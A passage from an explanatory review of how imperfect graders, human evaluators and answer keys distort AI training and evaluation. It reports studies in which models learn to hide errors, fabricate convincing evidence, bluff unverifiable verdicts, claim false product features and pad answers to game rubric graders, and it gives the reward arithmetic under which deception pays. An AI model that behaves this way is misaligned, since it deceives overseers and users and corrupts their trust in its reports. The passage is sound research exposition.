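Binary RAR gives full credit to unsettled claims, but it gives the same credit to "I don't know", so a model gains nothing by adding such claims. Many rewards lack that safeguard and give more credit for statements the grader can't confirm, such as "the program is correct" or "the installation worked", than for admitting failure or doubt. A model can then raise its reward by making such statements more often, whether or not they are true.

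### Evaluators who see only part of the work

Human feedback can have this effect when people judge a task from an incomplete record. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a model that predicts which outputs people will choose, like the one WebGPT used to pick its answers. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove results about what RLHF can teach a model when the evaluator sees only part of what happened.

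In their first example, an agent installs graphics software on a user's computer, and the evaluator sees only a log. The agent can suppress error messages, so an empty log means either that it hid a failure or that it never tried. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the evaluator would give −5 points for a visible failure, 0 for a skipped installation and −8 for a failure they knew the agent had hidden. An evaluator who thinks there is a 20% chance that an empty log hides a failure scores it at −1.6. Hiding a failure therefore earns 3.4 points more than showing it, although the evaluator would score it 3 points lower if they knew. With these numbers, hiding a failure scores worse than showing it only if the evaluator thinks the chance of a hidden failure is above 62.5%.

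Lang and colleagues call it *deceptive inflation* when an agent gets a higher score, and the evaluator overestimates it by more, than if it had done what is truly best for the evaluator.

The other effect is *overjustification*, in which the agent gives up some real performance to make its success visible. In the second example, the agent installs a Python library, and a successful installation leaves nothing in the log. If the evaluator suspects that the agent skipped the job, the agent can get a higher reward by switching on detailed logging. The log then proves that the installation worked, but it also fills with text the evaluator would rather not read. The evaluator underestimates the agent less, but the true result is worse. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting reviewing last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

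They prove that at least one of the two effects must occur if the learned behavior, which scores best with the evaluator, isn't truly the best, and the truly best behavior doesn't also get the top score. On average, the score an evaluator gives minus the score they would give with full knowledge equals their overestimation minus their underestimation. The learned behavior gets a higher score than the best behavior but deserves a lower one, so this difference must be larger for the learned behavior. That requires either more overestimation, which is deceptive inflation, or less underestimation, which is overjustification.

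The proof assumes unlimited feedback and a log that depends only on what happened. It also assumes that the evaluator judges each log without knowing how the agent usually behaves.

If developers knew what the evaluator could see and what the evaluator believed about the rest, they could correct for both. In four small simulations where ordinary RLHF failed, this correction produced the best behavior in three, but in the fourth the agent kept hiding errors. A successful installation looks the same in the log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so developers can't learn from the evaluator's choices how much the evaluator would mind the suppression. For real tasks, nobody knows the evaluator's beliefs exactly. Developers can also let a second model see the whole record and reward it for exposing deception, which reduced deception by small agents in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via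 Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

### People's error rates before and after training

An evaluator can also miss things because they have too little time. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people judged a model's answers before and after the model was trained on rewards meant to imitate human approval. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes and access to the story. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to test it.

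For the story questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of such arguments and one on general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, the reward depended only on the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly written a few simple tests themselves.

| Task and reward | Wrong answers that people accepted, before → after | All judgments that were wrong, before → after |
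|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Stories, general reward | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

After the model was trained, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of its answers, but the share of correct answers hardly changed. The trained model invented more convincing quotations and statistics, and its arguments for wrong answers contradicted themselves less often. Its programs were harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests. One program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the evaluator's first test.

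Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) later checked the experiment's code and reported serious problems in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. The reward models for the story task were given the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it. The code also cut the stories so short that, in about 86% to 88% of examples, the model being trained couldn't have worked out the answer either.

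Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full stories, switched to a newer model that could fit them, and had it reason before answering. Training with the general reward now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. The new setup showed none of the original's *reward hacking*, in which the reward rises without an improvement in what it is supposed to measure. Reward hacking also disappeared when they kept the newer model but went back to the shortened stories and the reward model that saw no story, although accuracy then stayed close to chance.

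A model learned to answer correctly when training included access to the story, and learned very little when it didn't. The original experiment is therefore still a useful example of training with a grader that can't settle the claims it rewards, but it is poor evidence about RLHF in general. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study or retrain the models on the other two rewards. They found that the code cut off roughly 30% of the programming problems, and that a limit on answer length may have encouraged dense programs. They accept that training on approval can create an incentive to mislead.

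*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence about unsettled claims. A small language model, Llama 3 8B, acted as a shopping assistant for a customer who wanted a certain feature. The researchers controlled what the assistant knew about whether the cheapest product had it. When the assistant did not have this information, it claimed that the product had the feature 20.9% of the time before it was trained for immediate customer satisfaction and 84.5% of the time afterward. When it knew that the product lacked the feature, the same training raised the rate from 11.8% to 67.9%.

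Liang and colleagues also estimated what the model "believed" from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. They concluded that training had made the model less committed to reporting the truth, rather than more confused about it.

### Bluffing or looking for the bug

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, worked out how large the reward for a checkable answer must be to stop a model from learning to give an uncheckable one instead. Their main example is a model that reads a Python function and decides whether it works. The model can answer BUGGY and give an input on which the function fails, which a program can check, or it can answer CORRECT, which no finite set of tests can fully confirm.

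One function in their data should compute a term in an arithmetic progression, but a changed constant makes it multiply the step by n − 2 instead of n − 1. With a first term of 1 and a step of 2, the fifth term should be 9, but the function returns 7. A model that gives this input has proved that the function is faulty, but if it answers CORRECT instead, it is bluffing.

The model receives a reward of *b* for answering CORRECT, whether or not the program is correct. It receives *r* for answering BUGGY if it gives an input that exposes a bug, and nothing if the input doesn't. Bottman and Oblomkov could have tested the programs that the model called correct, but they chose not to, so that each faulty program would represent one whose bug tests would miss.

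Let *p* be the chance that the model's input works when it tries to show a bug. On a faulty program, an attempt earns *pr* on average and a bluff earns *b* for certain. The attempt is worth more when

pr > b, or equivalently pr/b > 1

The training method is again GRPO, which compares each answer with its group's average. Suppose a group has *n* answers about a faulty program, and *k* of them bluff. The group's average reward is [kb + (n − k)pr]/n. Subtracting this from each kind of answer's expected reward gives

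bluff: (n − k)/n × (b − pr)

attempt: k/n × (pr − b)

The two always have opposite signs. If b is larger than pr, every group that contains both kinds of answer pushes the model toward bluffing, whatever the proportions.

One of the two code models, a version of Qwen2.5-Coder with 3 billion parameters, starts with p = 0.735. If CORRECT earns 1 point, r must therefore be more than 1/0.735, or about 1.36. A reward of 1.2 is too low because an attempt then earns only 0.88 on average, even though finding a bug earns more than missing it. In a group with three bluffs and five attempts, the average reward is about 0.93. Bluffs earn 0.07 more than that and attempts average 0.04 less, so training makes bluffs more common.

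A grader that gave no reward for CORRECT would have the opposite problem. The model would earn nothing for recognizing a working program, so it could only gain by calling every program buggy.

### Testing the threshold

Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule on two code models and on logic puzzles with exact answers. In each puzzle, the model is given some facts and rules and must decide whether a goal follows from them. It receives a reward of b for claiming without proof that the goal follows. It receives r for saying that the goal doesn't follow, if it also lists everything that does follow and the list passes a check. A puzzle where the goal doesn't follow corresponds to a faulty program.

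A third task used grade-school math problems and a reward like those used for confidence targets. A correct answer earned 1, "I don't know" earned 0 and a wrong answer earned −λ. Adding λ to all three rewards doesn't affect GRPO, which responds only to differences between them. "I don't know" then earns λ and a correct answer earns 1 + λ, so the threshold is p(1 + λ)/λ = 1. A model that is right 70.1% of the time does better on average by answering as long as λ is below about 2.3. In this task, "I don't know" is the statement rewarded without a check, so a model bluffs by claiming not to know answers it could have given.

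Bottman and Oblomkov measured honesty as the share of faulty programs that the model called buggy, or the equivalent on the other tasks. They counted a run as collapsed if honesty ended at 20% or less, and as surviving if it ended at 60% or more. The table gives the two closest values of pr/b they found on either side of the change, using the value of p from before training.

| Task | p | All runs collapsed at | All runs survived at |
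|---|---|---|---|
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Code, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Logic, two-level proofs | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Same, after extra training | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Logic, three-level proofs | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Same, after extra training | 0.77 | none | 1.07 |
| Grade-school math | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run above 1 collapsed on any task. This is a good result for a rule with no fitted constants, but the ranges for code are wide, and most of the values come from a single run. Some runs just below 1 also did not collapse, which the rule doesn't predict.

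### A reward that lets the model improve

Those runs recovered because p, the success rate, rose during training. A checker rewards only attempts that work, so the model gets better at making them. On the logic puzzles with two-level proofs, p rose from 0.77 to about 0.86 or 0.87. In the four runs that started at pr/b = 0.95, this raised the ratio to 1.06 or 1.07, and all four recovered to between 68% and 85% honesty.

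To test this explanation, Bottman and Oblomkov built a control that rewarded honest verdicts at random. It gave a reward of r with a probability equal to the starting value of p, whether or not the model's attempt worked. The average reward was therefore the same at the start as with a real checker, but the model got no extra reward for improving. In nine pairs of runs below the threshold, all nine with random rewards collapsed. Of the nine with a real checker, five survived, two ended between the cutoffs and two collapsed.

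They describe this as a race. Below the threshold, each step makes attempts rarer, while the checker makes the remaining attempts better. Honesty recovers if the success rate rises far enough before attempts die out. For the harder puzzles at a ratio of 0.92, they used a simple model of the race to predict that each run with a checker had a 4% to 13% chance of recovering. They recorded this prediction before the three runs finished. None recovered, but they ended at 20% to 47% honesty, compared with 0.2% or less for the runs with random rewards.

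Luck matters near the threshold. Two runs at 0.93 looked alike for the first 30 steps, but only one survived. A developer who tries a reward once and gets an honest model can't be sure the same reward would work again.

### Why honesty first falls

The simple rule considers only faulty programs, but the training data also contains working ones. On those, CORRECT is the right answer, and training on them makes the model more likely to give that verdict everywhere. Bottman and Oblomkov's full condition for a training step to increase honesty is

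p̃r/b > 1 + κ

The term p̃ is the success rate weighted toward the faulty programs that still get both verdicts from the model, since only those affect which verdict it learns to give. The term κ (kappa) is how strongly working programs push the model toward CORRECT, relative to the push from faulty ones. It also depends on how much an update on one kind of program changes the verdict on the other, which the researchers measured inside the model.

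At first the model is unsure about many working programs, so κ is large. As it learns to call nearly all of them correct, the groups for those programs stop containing both verdicts and κ shrinks. The condition then approaches the simple rule again, with the current success rate in place of the starting one. A run just above the simple threshold therefore becomes less honest at first and more honest later.

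On the easier logic puzzles, at ratios of 1.07 and 1.25, honesty fell from 99% to between 84% and 94%, then recovered to between 94% and 98%. The early threshold on code was about 2.1, so at a ratio of 1.25 both models' honesty fell nearly to zero and was still recovering when training ended.

In one run at that ratio, the researchers removed the working programs from the training data. After ten steps, the Qwen model called 92% of faulty programs buggy, compared with 26% when working programs were included. But the training no longer taught it to recognize working programs, and by step 30 it called none of them correct, down from 80% before training.

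### Paying too much for bug reports

The same spillover sets an upper limit on r. If the reward for finding a bug is very large, the push toward BUGGY on faulty programs carries over to working programs and outweighs what the model learns from the working ones. Bottman and Oblomkov used measurements made before training to predict that this would start at a pr/b of about 2.2 for both code models.

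After training at a ratio of 2, the models called 79% and 78% of working programs correct, about as many as before training. At a ratio of 3, they called only 45% and 52% of them correct. But the models trained at a ratio of 3 recognized 93% and 87% of the faulty programs, so a test of only faulty programs would have made the training look very successful.

If CORRECT pays 1 point, r for the Qwen model should therefore be between about 1.36 and 2.9. At a ratio of 3, r is about 4.1. If a developer used that model on a codebase where one function in ten is faulty, and the error rates stayed the same, only about one in six of its bug reports would concern a real bug. The developer could run the inputs the model suggests, but would have to know the right output.

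### Paying generously first and cutting later

A model that has already improved can stay honest at a lower reward. Bottman and Oblomkov suggest starting with a generous reward and a real checker, and waiting until the model's success rate has risen. The developer can cut the reward to the planned r once the current success rate times that r exceeds b.

They first tried this on the easier logic puzzles. They trained the model for 100 steps at a ratio of 3, then cut the ratio to 0.95, calculated with the original success rate. The model stayed between 89% and 99% honest for the next 100 steps. Four runs trained at the lower reward from the start all fell to between 6% and 48% honest before recovering.

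When the generous phase gave random rewards instead, the model's success rate didn't improve. Its honesty fell to 29% after the cut, then recovered to 83%. Part of the benefit therefore seems to come from the model having already learned the other class of puzzles, which removes the early dip.

The difference was larger on the harder puzzles. A first phase that rewarded only answers with a valid proof or list raised the success rate from 0.66 to 0.77. After switching to a reward that gave credit for unproved claims, three runs with this first phase never fell below 67% honesty and ended at 78% to 82%. Three runs without it fell to between 4% and 15% and ended at 20% to 47%. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the first phase added 200 steps of training and the weaker runs were still improving when they stopped.

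On these puzzles the developer doesn't need to reward unproved claims, since both verdicts can come with a proof. Honesty stayed between 90% and 99.5% during the first phase, when unproved claims received no reward. The schedule would be more useful for code, where CORRECT has no such proof, but the researchers didn't test it there. On code, a long phase of rewarding unproved claims could also teach the model to report bugs in working programs.

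### What a bluffing model still represents

A collapsed model might have lost the ability to tell the two kinds of puzzle apart. To check this, Bottman and Oblomkov trained a probe on the model's internal activity before reinforcement learning began, then applied the unchanged probe to ten collapsed models on the easier puzzles.

Given one random puzzle of each kind, the probe still ranked the two correctly 92% to 99% of the time, so the information was still in the models even though they now nearly always claimed that the goal followed. But with its original cutoff, the probe also classified 55% to 98% of the unsolvable puzzles as solvable. Training had shifted the scores of both the model and the probe toward the rewarded verdict, while keeping the two kinds of puzzle separate.

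This supports the word "bluffing" better than the models' answers alone would, and it agrees with the shopping experiment. It doesn't show that the models intend to deceive anyone, but it suggests that more training on logic wouldn't fix the problem, because the reward causes it.

The models in these experiments had only 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, and training lasted at most 200 steps. Bottman and Oblomkov constructed the tasks so that one verdict was always rewarded without a check. A real coding reward would normally depend on some tests, so a bluff would be rewarded only when the tests missed the bug. The comparison between pr and b should still apply there, but nobody has shown that the exact thresholds hold for large models or open-ended questions.

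### Graders that give too much credit

Developers often have a language model grade answers to open-ended questions using a *rubric*, a list of things a good answer should contain, and reward the answer for each item the grader finds. A weak grader may credit an item that the answer doesn't contain. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured how these errors change a model's training.

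Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini as a weak grader or GPT-OSS-120B as a stronger one. A panel of three much more capable models then judged the same answers with the same rubrics. At regular intervals, the researchers counted the items that the training grader had newly credited but all three panel models rejected.

| Training grader | Medical questions: rejected by the panel | Science questions: rejected by the panel |
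|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39% at first, 65% later | 63% at first, 75% later |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21% throughout | 19–28% throughout |

In a test on the untrained model's answers, GPT-4o-mini had wrongly credited only 10.3% of all medical items, which would have given a developer little warning of what happened during training. That figure isn't directly comparable with the rejected share of new credits. Once a model has made the easy improvements, fewer new credits are deserved, so the rejected share can rise even if the grader makes no more mistakes than before. But the model trained with the weak grader also got worse on HealthBench, a separate medical test. It had lost a quarter of its earlier gain by the end of training, while the model trained with the stronger grader was still improving.

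Mahmoud and colleagues sorted more than 53,000 wrongly credited items into three types. In 36%, the answer met only part of a requirement. In about 35%, the grader credited something the answer only implied or left out. In 29%, the answer covered a related topic but not the specific point. The stronger grader made about a seventh as many of these errors, in nearly the same proportions.

Even the model trained with the stronger grader gave answers that were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant than the untrained model's. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the untrained one. The rubrics only added points for things an answer should include, so a false statement on a point they didn't cover didn't lower the score, just as when a grader defers to the model.

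Developers may be able to spot such problems before training. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained models to explain why a computer system had allowed or blocked an action. They had the system's exact rules, so they could calculate which reasons mattered. One of their faulty graders checked whether the listed reasons were enough to explain the decision but ignored unnecessary ones. The model learned to list about eight reasons when three were enough. The grader gave its explanations an average of 0.940, while their true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. When the researchers used the true score as the reward instead, it rose to 0.871.

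Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues tested each grader on pairs of explanations whose true scores they knew. The grader that ignored padding scored the worse explanation higher in 21% of pairs and usually scored explanations too high. Together with a short trial run, this kind of test predicted the type of failure but not the amount of damage, which varied widely when they repeated the experiment with other setups.

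### Auditing a sample of accepted answers

Such a test needs someone who knows the true scores. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves with a thought experiment that the grader's verdicts can't supply them. The same grader accepts the same answers in two imagined worlds, but in one world all of those answers are correct and in the other some are wrong. Training produces identical records in both, so no method that uses only those records can tell the worlds apart. Such a method also can't guarantee to make wrong answers rarer without making correct ones rarer too, since the correct answers in one world could be the wrong ones in another.

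Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign in the model itself. They measured how likely the model was to write a rubric-guided answer when it couldn't see the rubric. In all four main runs, this likelihood closely followed the panel's scores and peaked at about the same time, so a developer could have used it to decide when to stop. The proof doesn't rule out such patterns, but it means that nobody can rely on them in every case without some outside information about which answers are correct.

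An audit can supply that information. A person or a stronger grader checks some of the accepted answers, and training then makes those found to be wrong less likely. Moya and colleagues adjust this correction so that, in theory, it doesn't slow the growth in accepted answers. Any drop in wrong accepted answers must then come with a rise in correct ones.

The experiment tested the method on a very small model, Qwen2-0.5B, which had to replace a sequence of digits according to rules. The grader checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with those two digits right and the earlier ones wrong. With ordinary training, the grader accepted 99.4% of answers but only 2.2% were correct. Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers raised the share of correct answers to 95.2%, and auditing all of them raised it to 97.2%. The task made cheating unusually easy, and the audits were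 always right. The theory also assumes that the grader never rejects a correct answer.

*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) compares ways to change the reward after an audit. Suppose an accepted answer earns 1 point and a rejected one 0. If an auditor checks a quarter of the accepted answers and gives the wrong ones 0, an accepted wrong answer still earns 0.75 points on average. To bring that average to 0, the auditor has to give each wrong answer they catch −3 points, because 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−3) = 0.

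The same calculation applies to the model that reads Python functions. If an auditor checked a quarter of its CORRECT verdicts and withheld the reward for bluffs, a bluff would earn 0.75 on average instead of 1, and the reward for a working bug report would have to exceed about 1.02 instead of 1.36. With the −3 penalty, a bluff would earn nothing on average, so any positive reward for bug reports would pass the simple threshold. These figures assume that the auditor finds every bug. If the auditor also has only a set of tests, a bluff about a bug those tests miss still earns its full point.

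## Answer keys that are incomplete or wrong

For most tests, an auditor judges answers against a key that people wrote in advance. The key may omit a correct answer or include a false one. For example, if the question is "In which field did Marie Curie win a Nobel Prize?", the key might list only physics, although she also won in chemistry. In either case, a grader that compares answers with the key marks a right answer wrong, and the final score doesn't show the error.

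### Search results that nobody has judged

Researchers who test search engines faced this problem long before chatbots existed. They use test collections, which consist of documents, topics to search for, and a list of the documents relevant to each topic. Ideally, someone judges every document for every topic. That is possible for a small collection, but an average collection at TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations, has about 800,000 documents and 50 topics, which is too many combinations to judge.

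TREC therefore uses *pooling*. Research groups run their search engines on the topics and submit ranked lists of results. The organizers merge the top results from many of these lists (up to 100 per list in one of the larger rounds) and have people judge the pool, usually 1,000 to 2,000 documents per topic. Documents outside the pool go unjudged and count as irrelevant under the usual measures.

This is the closed-world assumption again, and it is mostly right, since nearly every document in a large collection is irrelevant to any given topic. But a search engine that didn't contribute to the pool loses points for finding relevant documents that all the others missed. Lecture slides from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, *Advanced Topics in Information Retrieval* (2014), warn that the practice "induces a bias against new systems".

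Buckley and Voorhees (2004), in *Retrieval Evaluation with Incomplete Information*, proposed a measure called bpref that uses only the judged documents. It checks how often a system ranks a document judged irrelevant above one judged relevant. For a topic with R relevant documents,

bpref = (1/R) × Σ (1 − n/R)

The sum runs over the relevant documents the system retrieved. For each one, n is the number of documents judged irrelevant that rank above it, up to a maximum of R.

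Suppose the assessors found two relevant documents, A and B, and several irrelevant ones, including X. An older system in the pool returned A, X and B, in that order. A new system returns C, D, A, X and B, in that order, and the assessors haven't judged C or D. For the new system, no judged irrelevant document ranks above A, so A scores 1. X ranks above B, so B scores 1 − 1/2. The average is 0.75.

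The table compares this with average precision, a common measure. For each relevant document, average precision takes the share of results down to and including that document that are relevant, or 0 if the system missed the document. The score is the average of these shares.

| Measure | Older system: A, X, B | New system: C, D, A, X, B |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision, unjudged documents count as irrelevant | 0.83 | 0.37 |
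| bpref | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Average precision if C and D are in fact relevant | 0.42 | 0.95 |

If C and D are relevant, the usual rule puts the two systems in the wrong order. With bpref the systems tie, so the new one no longer loses points for C and D, but it doesn't gain any. If C and D are irrelevant, bpref scores the new system too high, because with those two judgments it would score 0.

Buckley and Voorhees tested bpref by deleting judgments at random from three TREC collections and checking whether the ranking of systems stayed essentially the same. With bpref, the ranking held until half the judgments were gone in the noisiest collection, and until three quarters were gone in another. It generally changed sooner with the older measures.

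However, random deletion affects all systems alike, so this test can't show whether bpref is fair to a system that didn't contribute to the pool. As Buckley and Voorhees acknowledge, leaving out unjudged documents is safe if a relevant document at a given rank is as likely to be in the pool as an irrelevant one. A very unusual system might retrieve irrelevant documents that no earlier system had returned, and bpref would ignore them and overrate the system.

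The first software for bpref also had a mistake, which *bpref bug* (Buckley, 2005) corrected. The program ignored irrelevant documents that a system had rightly left out of its results. In Buckley's example, the assessors had judged six documents relevant and four irrelevant, and a system returned one irrelevant document followed by four relevant ones. The old program scored this 0. But each of the four relevant documents ranks above the three irrelevant ones that the system left out, so the correct score is (4 × 3/4)/6, or 0.5. When there are fewer judged irrelevant documents than relevant ones, the corrected formula divides the number of irrelevant documents ranked above each relevant one by the total number judged irrelevant, instead of by the total number judged relevant.

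Researchers can now also have a language model judge the documents that nobody has read. C and D would then count for or against the new system, but the model's mistakes would become part of the answer key. If a search engine uses the same model to rank its results, documents that the model wrongly marks as relevant will tend to appear near the top and count as successes.

### Right answers missing from the key

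Keys for question answering are usually short lists of accepted answers. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) checked several ways of grading with such lists against human judgments. Across 141 answers, exact matching rejected all 26 wrong answers but also 48 of the 115 correct ones. A looser rule, which accepted any response that contained a listed answer, rejected 19 correct answers and accepted two wrong ones.

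An LLM judge can recognize a listed answer in different words, but it has no list of the correct answers that the key omits. Feng and colleagues examined 26 answers that a dataset labeled wrong but their own annotators judged correct. On a scale from 0 to 1, judges that saw only the key gave these answers average scores of 0.29 to 0.34. Judges that also received retrieved facts gave them average scores of 0.65 to 0.78.

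Those 26 answers were all cases where the key had failed, so they don't show how often the key fails. In a larger set of 624 answers, a judge that used the key to accept or reject each answer made 71 errors. It accepted five wrong answers and rejected 66 correct ones, mostly because the key was incomplete.

A match with the key is much stronger evidence than a mismatch. On a fresh sample, the researchers estimated that about 4% of the answers the dataset marked correct were wrong, while about 30% of those it marked incorrect were right. VeriScore's rejections were also much less reliable than its acceptances.

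Feng and colleagues built a grader called FactForm around this difference:

1. A language model writes up to three Wikipedia searches from the question alone and turns the results into a short note. It doesn't see the answer at this stage, so it can't look for evidence that fits it.
2. The judge fills in a form. It records how the answer relates to the key, whether the note supports it, what the judge itself knows, and whether the answer contains a serious error.
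3. A program converts the form to a score. A match with the key earns 1. If there is no match, the note decides between 1 and 0.
4. If the answer differs from the key and the note doesn't settle the question, the score depends on the judge's own knowledge. The answer earns 0.75 if the judge thinks it is correct, 0.5 if the judge is unsure and 0 if the judge thinks it is wrong.

A serious error cuts the score by three quarters, even when the answer matches the key. A tenth of the final score comes from the judge's overall estimate of whether a careful fact-checker would accept the answer.

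If a model answered "chemistry" to the question about Curie, a grader with only the answer key would reject it. FactForm would find the prize on Wikipedia and give the answer nearly full marks. An answer that nobody could confirm or refute would earn about half marks.

| Grader | Average score for wrong answers | Average points lost by correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.010 | 0.821 |
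| Judge with the key, accept or reject | 0.027 | 0.198 |
| FactForm | 0.073 | 0.082 |

FactForm takes far fewer points from correct answers than the key-based judge does, but gives more to wrong ones. With these error rates, its average error is lower if more than about 28% of the answers are correct. The key-based judge would be the better choice for a very weak model on hard questions.

Mistakes in grading can also make a model withhold good answers. Some systems show an answer only if the model's confidence is above a threshold. Developers adjust the model's stated confidence by comparing it with graded answers, usually choosing the adjustment with the lowest Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the confidence and the grade (1 for correct, 0 for wrong).

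In one case, a model gave a correct answer with a confidence of 1.00, and an adjustment lowered the confidence to 0.72. The squared differences from the true grade of 1 are 0 and 0.08, so the original confidence is better. Exact matching graded the answer 0, which changes the squared differences to 1 and 0.52 and makes the adjusted confidence look much better. In general, a grading error shifts the comparison by twice the error times the gap between the two confidences. Exact matching makes nearly all its errors in one direction, so the shifts add up.

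With a threshold of 0.8, using the confidence adjustments that developers would have chosen by exact matching meant showing 57.4 fewer correct answers per 100 than using the model's original confidence, while withholding only 7.8 more wrong ones. When Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment with new questions, the adjustment chosen by exact matching again did worse under human grades, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

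### Judges that overrule the key

An LLM judge usually has some knowledge of the question and may disagree with the key. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested how judges handle this disagreement by replacing correct keys with false ones. For one question about a goalkeeper, they changed the key from Gianluigi Buffon to Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer. The judge then graded two answers, and was supposed to accept the one that matched the false key and reject the one that gave the real fact.

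The drop was largest on SciQ, a set of science questions. These are the results when the researchers picked the false key at random from other answers of the same type:

| Judge | Accuracy with the original key | Accuracy with the false key |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |

When the replacement key matched the judge's own answer, the judge's accuracy hardly changed. Accuracy fell further when the false key named a famous person than when it named an obscure one. More detailed instructions, worked examples and asking the judge to reason step by step didn't solve the problem, and larger models weren't consistently better. But the reasoning version of Qwen did much better than the standard one, and GPT-5 hardly had the problem.

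A judge that ignored the false key and relied only on its own knowledge would have accepted the true answer, rejected the false one, and scored 0%. A judge that rejected both answers, one because it is false and the other because it isn't in the key, would have scored near 50%. Lee and colleagues found that the drop was especially large for answers that matched the false key. If that also holds for GPT-4o on SciQ, the model must have rejected the true answer about half the time or more. So a judge may refuse to credit a false answer that matches a bad key and still not credit the true one.

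Lee and colleagues count any departure by the judge from the answer key as a failure. This makes sense for their experiment, because they made the keys false on purpose and told the judge to use them. It also makes sense for many real tests, because a judge trained a year ago may have outdated information about who holds a title, and some tests use invented facts to check whether a model uses the text it is given. If the judge silently replaces the key with its own answer, the score partly measures how well the model's answers match the judge's.

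But keys can also be wrong by accident, and then the judge's objection is useful. How much weight it deserves depends on how often each of them is wrong. If the key is wrong with probability *e* and the judge with probability *j*, independently, and we ignore cases where both are wrong, the chance that the key is at fault when they disagree is

e(1 − j) / [e(1 − j) + (1 − e)j]

| Key is wrong | Judge is wrong | Key is at fault in a disagreement |
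|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 16% |
| 30% | 10% | 79% |
| 30% | 50% | 30% |

A judge should rarely overrule a carefully checked key. It should often overrule a poor key, but only on questions it can answer. Keys are most likely to contain mistakes on very hard questions, which the judge may be unable to answer.

A judge's own sense of what is correct isn't a safe replacement for an answer key either. In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) had eleven models grade answers without a key. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, the models' F1 scores were between 86 and 91 on questions they could answer themselves and between 33 and 55 on the others. Lin and colleagues caution that much of this gap arises because the judges found correct answers easier to grade than wrong ones. All eleven were too generous, and the share of answers they accepted was on average 11 to 22 percentage points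 higher than the share that were correct.

A developer can have the judge grade against the key and separately flag questions where it thinks the key is wrong. A person can then check the flagged questions, although someone still has to decide when an objection justifies changing the key.

### When the model is right and the key is wrong

As models improve, errors in the answer key account for more of these disagreements. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from theoretical physicists. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. They asked for numerical answers wherever possible, so that a program could check them without having to recognize equivalent formulas written in different forms.

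GPT-6 Astra, with web search and the ability to run code, solved 49 of the 50. At first its score looked lower, because its answers to several other problems didn't match the key. When Chandra and colleagues went back to the physicists who had supplied those problems, they found subtle errors in the human solutions. After the physicists corrected them, Astra's answer was right in every case.

The remaining problem asked for an equation that produces a given curve. No model solved it, and the researchers concede that the intended solution plays on the terms in the question. Two other questions didn't fully specify their conventions, so the key now allows for the different choices the models made.

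Rechecking only the answers that differ from the key can raise a score but never lower it, because nobody looks for wrong answers that match a wrong key. This hardly matters in *TheoPhysEval*, where a model is very unlikely to arrive at the same wrong number as the key by chance. It could matter more on a multiple-choice test.

Chandra's team already had experts available, but for older tests someone has to recruit them afterward, as Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) did in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* They asked physicists to review apparent errors, most of them from GPT-5.6 Sol, on six physics benchmarks. Of 308 cases, 194 came from a faulty question or answer key, 95 from a grader that rejected a correct answer, and only 19 from a mistake by the model.

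Many of the grader's errors were simple. In one problem, the model had to find the tension in a rope around three balls, each of weight P. It answered P/(3√6), and the key gave √6P/18. The two are equal, but the grader compared how the formulas were written and scored the model's answer 0. A similar weakness in a rule-based checker led a model trained with TruthRL's reward to decline almost every question.

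Other questions had more than one right answer. One asked for the lowest energy of a magnetic model without stating which of two standard conventions to use. The two conventions give energies that differ by a factor of four, so an AI could solve the problem correctly and still have an even chance of not matching the answer key. The reviewers added the missing formula.

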